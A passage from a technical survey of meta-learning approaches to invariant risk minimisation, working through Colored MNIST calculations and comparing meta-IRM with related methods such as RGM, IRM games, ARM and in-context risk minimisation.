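For the correspondence to hold, the inner loop should change mainly the head, although meta-IRM's trial step updates every weight in the network. Bae and colleagues draw here on a finding about MAML from Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019). *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* measured how much each layer's output changes when a MAML-trained network adapts to a new task. The similarity before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), was above 0.9 for the layers below the head and less than 0.5 for the head. Freezing everything below the head at test time lowered MiniImagenet accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

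Bae and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for meta-IRM without the auxiliary term, shortly before training converged. The changes were again mostly in the head.

Raghu and colleagues point out that few-shot tasks assign classes to output units differently, so the head has to change between tasks. The first unit may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. This cause of the MAML result is absent from Colored MNIST, where the labels mean the same thing in both environments, so the evidence for meta-IRM has to come from measuring meta-IRM itself.

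Two-loop training can also work without adapting the head. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, froze the head in the inner loop and adapted only the layers below it. With five examples per class, this scored 66.5% on MiniImagenet, against 61.8% for MAML in the same set-up. Which layers adapt depends partly on the step size the designer sets for each.

Even a clear change in the head only partly supports the claim. If a head is optimal in an environment, the gradient of that environment's risk with respect to the head is zero, so a trial step does not change the head. If a predictor satisfied IRM's constraint, its head would therefore barely change in any training environment. The measured change suggests that adaptation happens in the right place, but also that the constraint did not yet hold at that point in training.

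### What the inner loop leaves out

Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, rewrite IRM so that the constraint is explicit:

$$\min_{\varphi,\, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_w R_e(w \circ \varphi) = 0 \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

If a loss is convex in the head, the head is optimal exactly when the loss's gradient with respect to it is zero. Meta-IRM imposes no such condition, and its inner loop falls short of one in several ways.

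One gradient step usually stops far from the optimum. For the pooled colour-only predictor, a step with $\alpha = 1$ on the first environment raised the size of the logits from 1.735 to 1.785, about a tenth of the way to that environment's optimum of 2.197.

The trial step also changes the representation, which IRM holds fixed while it compares heads, so the step can bring back a feature that the representation had dropped. Suppose a model's logit is $a$ times the shape bit plus $b$ times the colour bit. The best shape-only predictor has $a = \ln 3$ and $b = 0$. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is zero in both environments, but its gradient with respect to $b$ is −0.300 in the first and −0.225 in the second. After one step with $\alpha = 1$, the two copies have colour weights of 0.300 and 0.225. Colour helps in both environments, so the meta-losses fall from 0.562 each to 0.503 and 0.500.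 Earlier calculations left the shape predictor unchanged because they let the trial step alter only the size of the logits. When the step can change every weight, the shape predictor is no longer a stationary point of meta-IRM's main objective.

Most importantly, meta-IRM does not require any single head to be optimal in every environment. IRM's lower-level problem requires the same head to minimise the risk in every environment at once, which, as Yoshida and Slavakis stress, is different from minimising a combined loss. Meta-IRM instead creates a separate head for each environment. Its objective rewards heads that do well in the other environments, but the heads may remain different, and the deployed model uses none of them.

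The difference is clearest when there is no representation to learn. In *LightMIRM*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) apply meta-IRM to predicting car loan defaults across Chinese provinces, and repeat the claim that it solves IRM directly. Their predictor is a logistic regression on features from decision trees trained beforehand. They treat the whole regression as the head because they consider it too shallow to split. IRM's constraint then requires one set of weights that is optimal in every province. If some feature's link to default differs between provinces, such weights will usually not exist and the IRM problem will have no solution. The algorithm still returns an answer because it minimises the meta-losses and their spread.

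IRMv1 is not equivalent to IRM either. Kamath and colleagues studied the scalar-head version of the constraint in two-bit environments where shape predicts the label better than colour does. Representations that are not invariant can satisfy this version, and the predictor it selects relies on colour even more than the ERM predictor does. It selects the same predictor no matter how many training environments are added in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time.

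### If the head adapted fully

The inner loop would come closer to IRM if it changed only the head and ran until the head was optimal. Write $w_i$ for the best head for environment $i$ on top of the representation $\varphi$. The meta-loss of this head in environment $j$ is then

$$R_j(w_i \circ \varphi) = R_j(w_j \circ \varphi) + \big[ R_j(w_i \circ \varphi) - R_j(w_j \circ \varphi) \big]$$

The first term is the lowest loss any head can achieve in environment $j$ with these features. The bracket is the regret, the extra loss from using environment $i$'s head in $j$. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $w_i$ is also optimal in $j$.

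If every regret is zero, IRM's constraint holds. But meta-IRM adds the regret to the loss with a weight of one, so a representation with nonzero regret can have a lower total loss than one with zero regret if it predicts better, even though IRM's constraint would rule it out.

On Colored MNIST the exchange favours colour. With a colour-only representation, the best head for the first environment gives the label indicated by colour a probability of 0.9. Its loss in the second environment is

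$$-0.8 \ln 0.9 - 0.2 \ln 0.1 = 0.545$$

The best head for the second environment gives a probability of 0.8, and its loss in the first is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.8 - 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.362$$

The table repeats the calculation for the other representations. The sums are over the two environments, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the two meta-losses. Rounding accounts for small discrepancies.

| The representation keeps | Sum of best losses | Sum of regrets | Meta-losses | Total | $\sigma$ |
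|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 0.825 | 0.081 | 0.545 and 0.362 | 0.907 | 0.092 |
| shape | 1.125 | 0 | 0.562 and 0.562 | 1.125 | 0 |
| shape and colour | 0.692 | 0.070 | 0.454 and 0.308 | 0.762 | 0.073 |
| nothing | 1.386 | 0 | 0.693 and 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 |

IRM is restricted to the two rows with no regret and selects shape. The representation that keeps both features has the lowest sum of meta-losses. Shape has a lower full objective than colour only if the weight $\lambda$ of the auxiliary term exceeds 0.218/0.092, or about 2.4, and a lower one than the representation that keeps both only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 5.0. But Bae and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as very small.

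Environments that differ more would help. If colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment, it would have to match less than about 65% of the time in the second for shape to have the lowest total in the table. Even then, the representation that exactly minimises the total could still use colour slightly. Suppose the representation is a single score made up of shape and a small amount $b$ of colour, and the head can only rescale it. If colour matches the label more than half the time in both environments, the lowest achievable loss in each falls in proportion to $b$. The regret grows only with $b^2$, so adding a little colour always lowers the total. A larger weight on the regret reduces the amount of colour that minimises the total, but never to zero.

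Two other methods use the regret or the cross-environment loss openly. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, propose regret minimisation, or RGM. For each environment it trains one head on that environment and another on all the rest, and takes the difference between their losses as the regret. The objective is

$$\sum_e R_e(w \circ \varphi) + \lambda \sum_e \mathrm{regret}_e(\varphi)$$

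where $w$ is a further head, trained on all the environments, which the final model uses. In the Colored MNIST example, shape beats colour when $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.4, and beats the two features together when it exceeds about 6.0. Having its own weight for the regret lets RGM approach the constraint, which the plain sum of meta-losses cannot do.

Jin and colleagues also show that a held-out test can be stricter than IRM. In their example, the label depends only on whether a coordinate $X_2$ is positive, and the environments differ by a shift in another coordinate, $X_1$. A representation that keeps both coordinates satisfies IRM because the true rule is optimal in both environments. It fails under RGM because a head that also uses $X_1$ can separate the classes perfectly in one environment but make mistakes in the other. This can happen only when an environment has more than one optimal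 head.

*Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (Xu and Jaakkola, 2021) proposes transfer risk minimisation (TRM), which takes the best head for each environment and measures its loss in the other environment where that loss is highest. With two environments, each head has only one possible test environment, so the transfer risk equals the total in the table and is also lower for colour than for shape. Xu and Jaakkola say that their criterion does not require one head to be optimal in every environment, so it admits more representations than IRM does. They prove that a classifier can have a nearly optimal IRMv1 loss by using invariant features wherever training data are common, yet behave like an ERM model elsewhere. The best heads for different environments then give different predictions in the rare cases, so this classifier has a high transfer risk. The cross-environment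 loss can therefore detect failures that IRMv1 misses, although it allows others.

### What keeps the trained model from using colour

With small trial steps, the meta-IRM objective rewards gradient agreement between environments, which does not penalise the use of colour in these two training environments. With full adaptation, the objective favours using colour. Yet the networks that Bae and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST made little use of colour. Their ablations, which removed or changed one part of the method at a time, narrow down the possible reasons.

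| Variant | Accuracy, $p_e = 0.1$ | Accuracy, $p_e = 0.9$ | Estimated reliance on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.9 ± 0.9% | 70.4 ± 0.9% | 1% |
| No auxiliary term | 73.0 ± 0.8% | 64.2 ± 3.2% | 11% |
| First-order gradients | 62.6 ± 5.5% | 59.1 ± 6.3% | 4% |
| Same environment in both loops | 89.3 ± 1.6% | 13.6 ± 6.6% | 95% |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the model follows colour on a fixed share of the images and ignores it on the rest. Colour matches the label in 90% of one test set and 10% of the other, so the gap in accuracy between them is 0.8 times that share. By this estimate, ERM follows colour on about 90% of the images.

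Pairing different environments is clearly essential. Without the auxiliary term, the method already avoids relying on colour for nearly nine images in ten, and adding the term removes most of the remaining reliance. The first-order version fails differently, with low accuracy on both test sets. Its estimated accuracy on the images where it does not rely on colour is about 61%, against 71% for the full method. Its runs also vary so much that the 4% is hardly distinguishable from the other small figures.

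Trial steps that are too long could by themselves make colour score worse than shape. Suppose again that the representation encodes only colour and that the head's only weight is the size of the logits. The gradients in the two environments always differ by 0.1, so one trial step in each leaves the two copies $0.1\alpha$ apart, whatever the starting value. Full adaptation would leave them 0.81 apart. If $\alpha$ exceeds about 24, the copies are so far apart that no starting value brings the sum of their meta-losses below shape's 1.125. Shape has the same gradient in both environments, so its copies never separate.

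In this case the inner loop would reject colour by overshooting the optimum, which is the opposite of what the correspondence with IRM assumes. A network might overshoot at a much smaller $\alpha$, because many weights change its output at once. But the calculation lets only the head move, and if a long step can also bring colour back into a shape-only model, it harms that model too. Training with a range of step sizes, and also with the head solved to its optimum, would test this. If the model ignored colour only at intermediate or large step sizes, overshooting would be the likelier explanation. If it also ignored colour with the head at its optimum, the loss calculation above would be missing something important about networks.

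Second derivatives determine how a change in the starting weights alters the adapted copy. Xu and Jaakkola's analysis shows their role when the head is fully adapted. The gradient of the transfer risk with respect to the representation has two parts. The direct part makes the features work better with the current head. The indirect part changes the features so that training on one environment produces a head better suited to the other, and it depends on the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. First-order meta-IRM drops the corresponding information, and the ablation suggests that this mainly reduces accuracy and stability. However, the first-order version may just have needed different settings, which a separate search for its step sizes would show.

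**Gradient dropout.** The random factors have a mean of 1, so they leave the average trial step unchanged. To second order, they add about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_k g_k^2\, h_k$$

to the expected meta-loss. Here $p$ is the dropout rate, $g_k$ is the inner-loop gradient for weight $k$, and $h_k$ is the curvature of the other environment's loss in that weight. For $p = 0.1$ the factor in front of the sum is $\alpha^2/18$. The noise thus penalises long gradients along directions where the loss curves upwards, but it has little effect when the steps are small. Training with and without it at several step sizes would settle how much it contributes.

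Meta-IRM stops training early, when the validation losses in the two training environments are nearly equal. On Colored MNIST this comes close to selecting for invariance, because the environments differ only in how often colour matches the label. Equal losses therefore mean the average loss is the same whether colour matches or not. If the runs without the auxiliary term kept this stopping rule, the spread of the losses still influenced which model was reported.

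The obvious control is to train ERM with the same rule and meta-IRM for a fixed number of steps. ERM would probably not benefit much from the rule, because colour has the larger gradient from the start and the gap between the losses soon grows. Meta-IRM could benefit more if its training moves back and forth between models that use colour more and less, and the rule happens to pick one that uses it less.

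The equivalence claim needs a further test. Raghu and colleagues' ANIL, a version of MAML whose inner loop adapts only the head, roughly matched MAML on few-shot tasks. If meta-IRM works because its inner loop fits the head, a head-only version should rely on colour as little as the full version does, and a version that adapts only the layers below the head should rely on it more. Researchers could also freeze the trained representation, fit a new head to each environment and compute the regrets directly. That would show whether the representation lacks colour information or still contains it but the head doesn't use it.

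### Methods that keep a single head

An actual equivalence with IRM is possible. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each environment its own head, but the model always predicts with the average of all the heads. Each head is trained in turn to minimise the average's risk in its own environment, with the other heads held fixed. At equilibrium, changing any one head alone cannot lower the risk in its environment.

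Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that adding or rescaling allowed heads always gives another allowed head. Linear heads meet this condition. Under it, an environment can move the average to any allowed head by changing its own contribution. At equilibrium, no environment can reduce its loss this way, so the same average head is optimal in all of them.

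Colour fails this test because the best average logit is 2.197 in the first environment and 1.386 in the second. If both heads start at 1.735, the first environment's head rises to 2.659, the second's falls to 0.114, and the first's then rises to 4.280. Each further update widens the gap between the heads by another 1.62, so there is no equilibrium. With shape, the best average logit is $\ln 3$ in both environments, and the process stops at once. In practice, limits on weight size or training time end the updates for colour early, and the theorem does not cover where they end.

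*Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing* (2023), a paper on telling live faces from fakes, also trains one linear head per environment. After each gradient step, it moves every head towards the others, so they gradually merge. The paper includes a proof that its objective is equivalent to IRM. Meta-IRM has no averaging or merging step to force agreement.

BLOC-IRM, which Zhang and colleagues developed from the game, is the closest relative of meta-IRM among these methods. They wanted a single invariant head in place of an ensemble. Each iteration has three steps:

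1. Starting from the shared head, take one gradient step for each environment on that environment's risk.
2. Average the resulting heads to get a new shared head $w^*$.
3. Update the representation to reduce

$$\sum_e \Big[ R_e(w^* \circ \varphi) + \gamma \,\big\| \nabla_w R_e(w^* \circ \varphi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

BLOC-IRM's update treats $w^*$ as depending on the representation and differentiates through the head's gradient step, much as meta-IRM differentiates through its trial step. But BLOC-IRM evaluates the shared head it will deploy and keeps an explicit penalty for violating IRM's constraint. This penalty covers the whole head, not just a single scale factor as in IRMv1.

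Meta-IRM enforces invariance mainly through the penalty. If the head updates are plain gradient steps of equal size, averaging them gives the same result as one step on the average loss, which is how ERM would train the head. Averaging the best head for each environment would not enforce invariance either. With colour alone, the best heads correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, and averaging their logits gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.857. The gradients at this averaged head are −0.043 and 0.057, so it is optimal in neither environment. Its total loss is 0.846, compared with 1.125 for shape, so shape has the lower penalised loss only if the penalty weight is above about 55.

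Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing in training, where the squared gradients at the averaged head stayed high in both Colored MNIST environments without the penalty but fell quickly towards zero with $\gamma$ set to one million. Average accuracy over a range of test environments also depended on the type of penalty. It was 69.5% with the gradient penalty on the whole head, 67.1% with IRMv1's scalar version and 62.7% with V-REx's penalty. Recording the same gradients for meta-IRM's deployed head would show directly how close it comes to satisfying IRM's constraint.

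## Adapting to a new environment instead of ignoring it

An invariant predictor ignores unstable features even when they could improve its predictions in a new environment. In the Colored MNIST test set, the training correlation between colour and label is reversed. Shape alone gives 75% accuracy there, while using colour with the reversed correlation would give 90%. Some researchers therefore use meta-learning to train a model that infers its environment from data and adjusts its predictions to match. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as a map from a context $c$ (information about the current situation) to prediction parameters $\theta(c)$. MAML also fits this description, but it needs labelled examples of the new task, whereas the first two methods below use only unlabelled inputs.

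### What knowing the environment is worth

The table compares the log loss of the best shape-only predictor for Colored MNIST with that of the best predictor for each environment, which may use both shape and colour.

| Colour matches the label | Accuracy, shape only | Accuracy, best for the environment | Loss, shape only | Loss, best for the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 0.562 | 0.277 |
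| 80% | 75% | 80% | 0.562 | 0.415 |
| 70% | 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 10% | 75% | 90% | 0.562 | 0.277 |

When shape and colour conflict, the best predictor follows the more reliable one. Colour therefore changes decisions only if it matches the label more than 75% or less than 25% of the time. In between, it affects only the predictor's confidence, except at 50%, where it gives no information about the label.

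To collect this gain without labels, a model has to find out from the images alone how colour relates to the label. The colours by themselves reveal nothing, since half the digits are red in every environment. But shape is a noisy copy of the label, so the share of images in which shape and colour point to the same label is informative. If colour matches the label with probability $q$, that share is

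$$0.75q + 0.25(1 - q) = 0.25 + 0.5q$$

which is 70% and 65% in the two training environments and 30% in the test environment. Among 50 test images, about 15 should agree, give or take three. That is enough to detect the reversal, though not to tell the two training environments apart.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that a model can learn to use an unstable feature in a new environment without labels if two conditions hold. The stable feature must help to predict the label in that environment, and the stable and unstable features must be independent given the label. The method uses the stable feature to produce provisional labels and learns from them how the unstable feature relates to the label. It corrects for errors in the provisional labels, then combines the predictions from both features. Given enough unlabelled data, this works even if the stable predictor is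 barely better than chance.

On Colored MNIST, the correction changes which feature the combined predictor should follow. Provisional labels based on shape make reversed colour look 70% reliable. Shape is 75% reliable, so without the correction the predictor would follow shape and stay at 75% accuracy. Solving the formula above for $q$ gives 0.1, which means reversed colour is 90% reliable and the predictor should follow it instead.

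### Adaptive Risk Minimization

Instead of specifying how to use the unlabelled inputs, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a model to use them. Their framework, ARM, has a prediction model $g$ with parameters $\theta$ and an adaptation model $h$ with parameters $\phi$. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. Choose a training environment at random and draw $K$ labelled examples from it.
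2. Adapt the prediction model using the inputs alone: $\theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \dots, x_K; \phi)$.
3. Compute the average loss of the adapted model on the same examples, now using their labels:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(g(x_k; \theta'), y_k\big)$$

4. Update both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce this loss.

At test time, the user supplies a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new environment. The model adapts to them as in step 2 and then predicts their labels. Unlike meta-IRM, ARM uses the same environment in both loops, because it will adapt again after training. It can also reuse the same examples, since the adaptation step doesn't use the labels.

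Zhang and colleagues tested three forms of adaptation. ARM-CML passes each image through a context network and gives the average output to the prediction model as an extra input. ARM-BN changes only batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal signals by their mean and variance. During training, each batch comes from a single environment, and at test time ARM-BN computes these statistics from the test batch. ARM-LL learns a loss function that needs no labels and takes one gradient step on it.

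The table gives accuracy in the worst test environment, averaged over three runs. "BN adaptation" also recomputes the statistics on the test batch, but its training batches mix environments. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and each writer is an environment. The last two rows use photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and fog.

| | ERM | BN adaptation | ARM-CML | ARM-BN | ARM-LL |
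|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 74.3% | 75.1% | 88.7% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| FEMNIST, 35 new writers | 62.9% | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.6% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 22 new corruptions | 49.6% | 62.5% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, 22 new corruptions | 19.3% | 23.9% | 21.4% | 27.7% | 27.1% |

Much of the improvement on corrupted images comes from recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, which needs no meta-learning. ARM-BN, which also trains the model for that adaptation, has an average accuracy 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points higher than BN adaptation. Keeping environments separate in training also matters. When ARM-CML's training batches mixed environments, its worst-case accuracy fell from 88.7% to 78.2% on Rotated MNIST and from 67.7% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10-C.

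Seeing more of a writer's images can help the model classify an ambiguous character. One FEMNIST character could be a "2" or an "a", depending on the writer. The ARM model classified it as a "2" with only two images for adaptation, but correctly classified it as an "a" with 50 images from the same writer, which included clearer examples of both characters. But large batches are not always necessary. When images arrived one at a time, ARM-CML and ARM-BN came close to their full accuracy within 10 images on Rotated MNIST and 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C.

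Zhang and colleagues chose these problems because adaptation seemed likely to help, and the training data contained between 14 and 262 environments. None of the four data sets has a planted feature whose link to the label reverses.

### In-Context Risk Minimization

Averaging a batch into one summary can bury the single earlier image that matters for the current prediction. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, therefore use a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, which can consult each earlier input separately. Their method, In-Context Risk Minimization (ICRM), relies on in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to the material in its input without changing its weights. Training repeats three steps:

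1. Choose a training environment at random and draw a sequence of labelled examples from it.
2. At each position $j$, predict the label $y_j$ from the input $x_j$ and the earlier inputs $x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}$, without their labels.
3. Update the weights to reduce the total loss over all positions.

At test time, unlabelled inputs from the new environment arrive one by one, and each joins the context for the next prediction. The first position in a training sequence has no context, so the model also learns to predict without any.

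With an empty context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as the ideal ERM predictor. With a context $C_t$ of $t$ inputs from a training environment, Gupta and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, E)$$

Here $H$ is the conditional entropy, the lowest expected log loss achievable with the given information. A long enough context is therefore as good as being told the environment $E$. The proof assumes that some function of the current input and the context converges to whatever about the environment matters for that input. This requires unlabelled inputs to identify the relevant part of the environment, which may not hold for a spurious feature.

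Gupta and colleagues also argue that a larger set of inputs can restore invariance. In one example the label is

$$y = \alpha x_1 + \beta \mu_2^e + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_2^e$ is the average of a second feature $x_2$ in environment $e$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise. ERM has access only to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it uses $x_2$ as a stand-in for its average. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 1$, both features have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 within each environment, $x_1$ averages zero, and the mean square of $\mu_2^e$ is 1. ERM then learns $0.714x_1 + 0.571x_2$, with the wrong coefficient for $x_1$. A model that estimates $\mu_2^e$ from the context can use the true equation in every environment.

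The table shows average accuracy in new environments with no context and with 100 earlier inputs as context. Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection task with images from several hospitals. ICRM-Mix is a control whose training sequences mix the environments.

| | ERM | ICRM, none | ICRM, 100 | ICRM-Mix, none | ICRM-Mix, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
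| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 38.4% | 39.3% |

On FEMNIST, context raises accuracy by 9.1 points, most of it from the first 25 images, and the gain is much smaller if training mixes the writers. This is good evidence of adaptation. The largest advantage over ERM, on Camelyon17, is not good evidence of it, because the advantage appears without any context and ICRM-Mix matches it without using environment labels. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better features even for predictions that don't use it. They also trained the same transformer without context, and it scored 50.1% on Camelyon17 and 29.7% on Tiny ImageNet-C. The architecture alone therefore does not seem to explain the gains, although 50.1% is about chance on a two-class task and may just reflect a failed training run.

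### Where unlabelled context fails

A model trained on the two training environments of Colored MNIST gains little from learning to adapt. The best single predictor for both has an average loss of 0.354. Knowing which environment an image came from lowers this only to 0.346 and changes no predicted labels, because in both environments the best prediction follows colour whenever colour and digit shape disagree.

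Gupta and colleagues' theorem for new environments assumes that each of the two classes forms a Gaussian cluster of inputs. A long unlabelled context reveals the clusters but not which class each one belongs to. The algorithm in their proof finds the training environment whose clusters are closest and copies its labels. This works if the new environment is closer to a correctly labelled training environment than to any training environment with its two labels exchanged. Otherwise the algorithm swaps the classes.

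Colored MNIST fails this condition. Code shape and colour as 1 or −1, and suppose the context has revealed the average of each class.

| Environment | Class 1: average shape, colour | Class 0: average shape, colour |
|---|---|---|
| $p_e = 0.1$ | (0.5, 0.8) | (−0.5, −0.8) |
| $p_e = 0.2$ | (0.5, 0.6) | (−0.5, −0.6) |
| $p_e = 0.9$ | (0.5, −0.8) | (−0.5, 0.8) |

In the test environment, class 1 is at a distance of 1 from class 0 of the first training environment, but at least 1.4 from class 1 of either training environment. The algorithm would therefore swap the clusters' labels and score 10%. The features here are not Gaussian and a trained transformer need not follow this algorithm, but any method that measures similarity using all the features together could make the same mistake. A method that treats shape as stable can match the clusters by shape alone and label them correctly. In practice,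 ARM-CML outscored ERM on Colored MNIST in DomainBed, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an adaptive model can change how it uses colour there.

Sometimes the rule linking inputs to labels changes in a way that can't be detected from the inputs. For example, two hospitals might have similar patients and scanners but different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive model gains nothing from unlabelled data if the distribution of inputs varies independently of this rule.

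Slavutsky and Blei (2026) point out in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* that if the environment affects the label directly, there is generally no invariant representation, meaning one that makes the label independent of the environment. They propose modelling the effect and averaging over it. In their main model, each environment adds its own random constant to the model's score. Training estimates how much these constants vary, and the prediction for a new environment averages over them. For two classes and a symmetric link such as the logistic function, the averaging changes the model's confidence but not its decision. The method aims for good average performance over environments from the same population as the training ones, so it gives no guarantee against a reversal unlike anything in that population.

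### When the context has labels but comes from elsewhere

In-context learners for tables usually receive labelled examples. TabPFN, for example, is a pretrained transformer that takes rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. If the labelled rows come from one hospital and the new ones from another, the model can pick up a spurious correlation from the context.

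Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, measured this effect with simulated hospitals. Each patient's record contains a causal signal $C$, an equipment artefact $S$ and noise. The outcome depends on $C$ and on a hidden factor, such as demographics, that also influences $S$. The artefact therefore predicts the outcome without causing it, and its average level differs between hospitals. To measure a model's reliance on $S$, they replaced either $S$ or $C$ with values from another hospital and computed the

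$$\text{causal sensitivity ratio} = \frac{\text{average change in the prediction when } S \text{ is swapped}}{\text{average change in the prediction when } C \text{ is swapped}}$$

A value above 1 means that the model responds more to the artefact than to the cause.

For ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large weights), they prove that the ratio is proportional to the covariance of $S$ with the outcome divided by the covariance of $C$ with the outcome. No penalty strength brings it to zero. In the experiments, the measured ratio correlated with this quotient at 0.997 for ridge regression and 0.979 for TabPFN. Where the artefact was the stronger signal, going from 16 to 512 context examples raised the ratio for ridge regression from 2.00 to 3.48. Where the artefact was weak, the ratio fell from 1.09 to 0.79. A longer context from the wrong hospital only gives a more exact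 estimate of that hospital's correlations, while ICRM's context comes from the environment where it has to predict.

Vlontzos and colleagues propose two ways to change the context without retraining the model. Environment-stratified contexts take equal numbers of examples from each training hospital. S-swap adds a copy of each example that keeps the outcome but takes the artefact from a patient at another hospital. This weakens the link between $S$ and the outcome, but it requires an estimate of which features carry the artefact. The table gives the root-mean-square error in new hospitals when the artefact is strong.

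| | Ridge: ratio | Ridge: error | TabPFN: ratio | TabPFN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard context | 3.560 | 5.146 | 5.777 | 3.486 |
| Environment-stratified | 1.272 | 3.449 | 2.170 | 3.176 |
| S-swap | 0.926 | 3.387 | 0.067 | 3.539 |

S-swap cuts TabPFN's ratio by 98.8% and raises its average response to a change in the causal signal $C$ from 0.144 to 1.347, but it does not reduce the model's error in new hospitals. On data from 16,382 pancreas cells, with real differences between five measuring technologies and an artificially added confounder, S-swap lowered the ratio from 3.416 to 0.379 but raised the error from 1.74 to 9.12. Vlontzos and colleagues explain that the swapped examples do not resemble the output of any real technology, and recommend stratified contexts when accuracy also matters.

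The simulation suggests another reason to adapt. In its equations as written, only the average level of $S$ changes between hospitals, and its covariance with the outcome within each hospital stays the same. $S$ therefore still helps predict the outcome at a new hospital after subtracting that hospital's average, which can be estimated from unlabelled records. S-swap discards this information, whereas an adaptive method could keep it.

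### Speed of adaptation as evidence of causal direction

Adaptation can also help to find out which variables are causes. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, start from the idea that a model with the right causal structure should adapt faster when one part of the world changes. In their example, rain ($A$) causes people to open umbrellas ($B$). There are two ways to model the pair:

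$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

With enough data from one climate, both models fit equally well. If the climate changes, $P(A)$ changes but people's response to rain does not. The first model has to relearn only $P(A)$, while the second has to relearn both of its parts. If each variable has $N$ possible values, the first model relearns $N - 1$ parameters and the second relearns $N^2 - 1$, which is 9 and 99 for $N = 10$.

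The meta-transfer objective turns this difference into a training signal. In the inner loop, both models adapt to a short series of examples from the changed distribution. Their likelihoods, $L_{A \to B}$ and $L_{B \to A}$, are the products of the probabilities they give to the successive examples as they adapt, so a model that adapts quickly scores higher. The outer loop adjusts a single number $\gamma$ to reduce

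$$-\log\big[ s(\gamma)\, L_{A \to B} + (1 - s(\gamma))\, L_{B \to A} \big]$$

where $s$ is the logistic function and $s(\gamma)$ is the current belief that $A$ causes $B$. The derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is $s(\gamma) - s(\gamma + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. From a belief of 0.5 and with $\Delta = 1$, for example, the derivative is −0.231, so gradient descent raises the belief in the right direction.

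In simulations with $N = 10$, the causal model adapted faster, and most of the difference appeared within the first 10 to 20 examples. The belief in the correct direction approached 1 within 500 such series of examples, for both $N = 10$ and $N = 100$. These settings were very simple, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and the change always affected the cause.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, showed that the right causal model may not adapt faster when the effect changes instead of the cause. They argue that speed depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move, since the usual guarantees for gradient descent do not depend on the number of parameters. If the cause changes, the squared distance is at least $N$ times larger for the wrong model. If an intervention sets the effect independently of the cause, the wrong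 model can have the shorter distance, even though the parameter count slightly favours the right one (90 against 99 for $N = 10$). In one set of simulations with $N = 20$, the wrong model adapted faster after such interventions, but the right model adapted faster under an even mixture of changes to the cause and to the effect. Whether the method works therefore depends on which changes the data contain. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) later found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models.

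## Results on data with planted spurious correlations

Most of the evidence for meta-IRM comes from data sets in which the experimenters planted a spurious feature. They know which feature it is and how well a model can do without it, so they can compare each score with a known limit.

### Colored MNIST with all the data and with half

Bae and colleagues trained each method on the two standard Colored MNIST environments and averaged the results over ten trials. They then halved the training data, from 25,000 to 12,500 images per environment. The table gives accuracy on three test sets, where $p_e$ is again the probability that colour contradicts the label. The last column is an estimate of how often each model follows colour, calculated as before from the difference in accuracy between the first and last test sets.

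| | $p_e = 0.1$ | $p_e = 0.2$ | $p_e = 0.9$ | Estimated reliance on colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All the data** | | | | |
| ERM | 88.6% | 79.7% | 16.4 ± 0.8% | 90% |
| IRMv1 | 71.4% | 70.8% | 66.9 ± 2.5% | 6% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 71.1% | 68.6 ± 1.2% | 4% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.8% | 70.4 ± 0.9% | 1% |
| **Half the data** | | | | |
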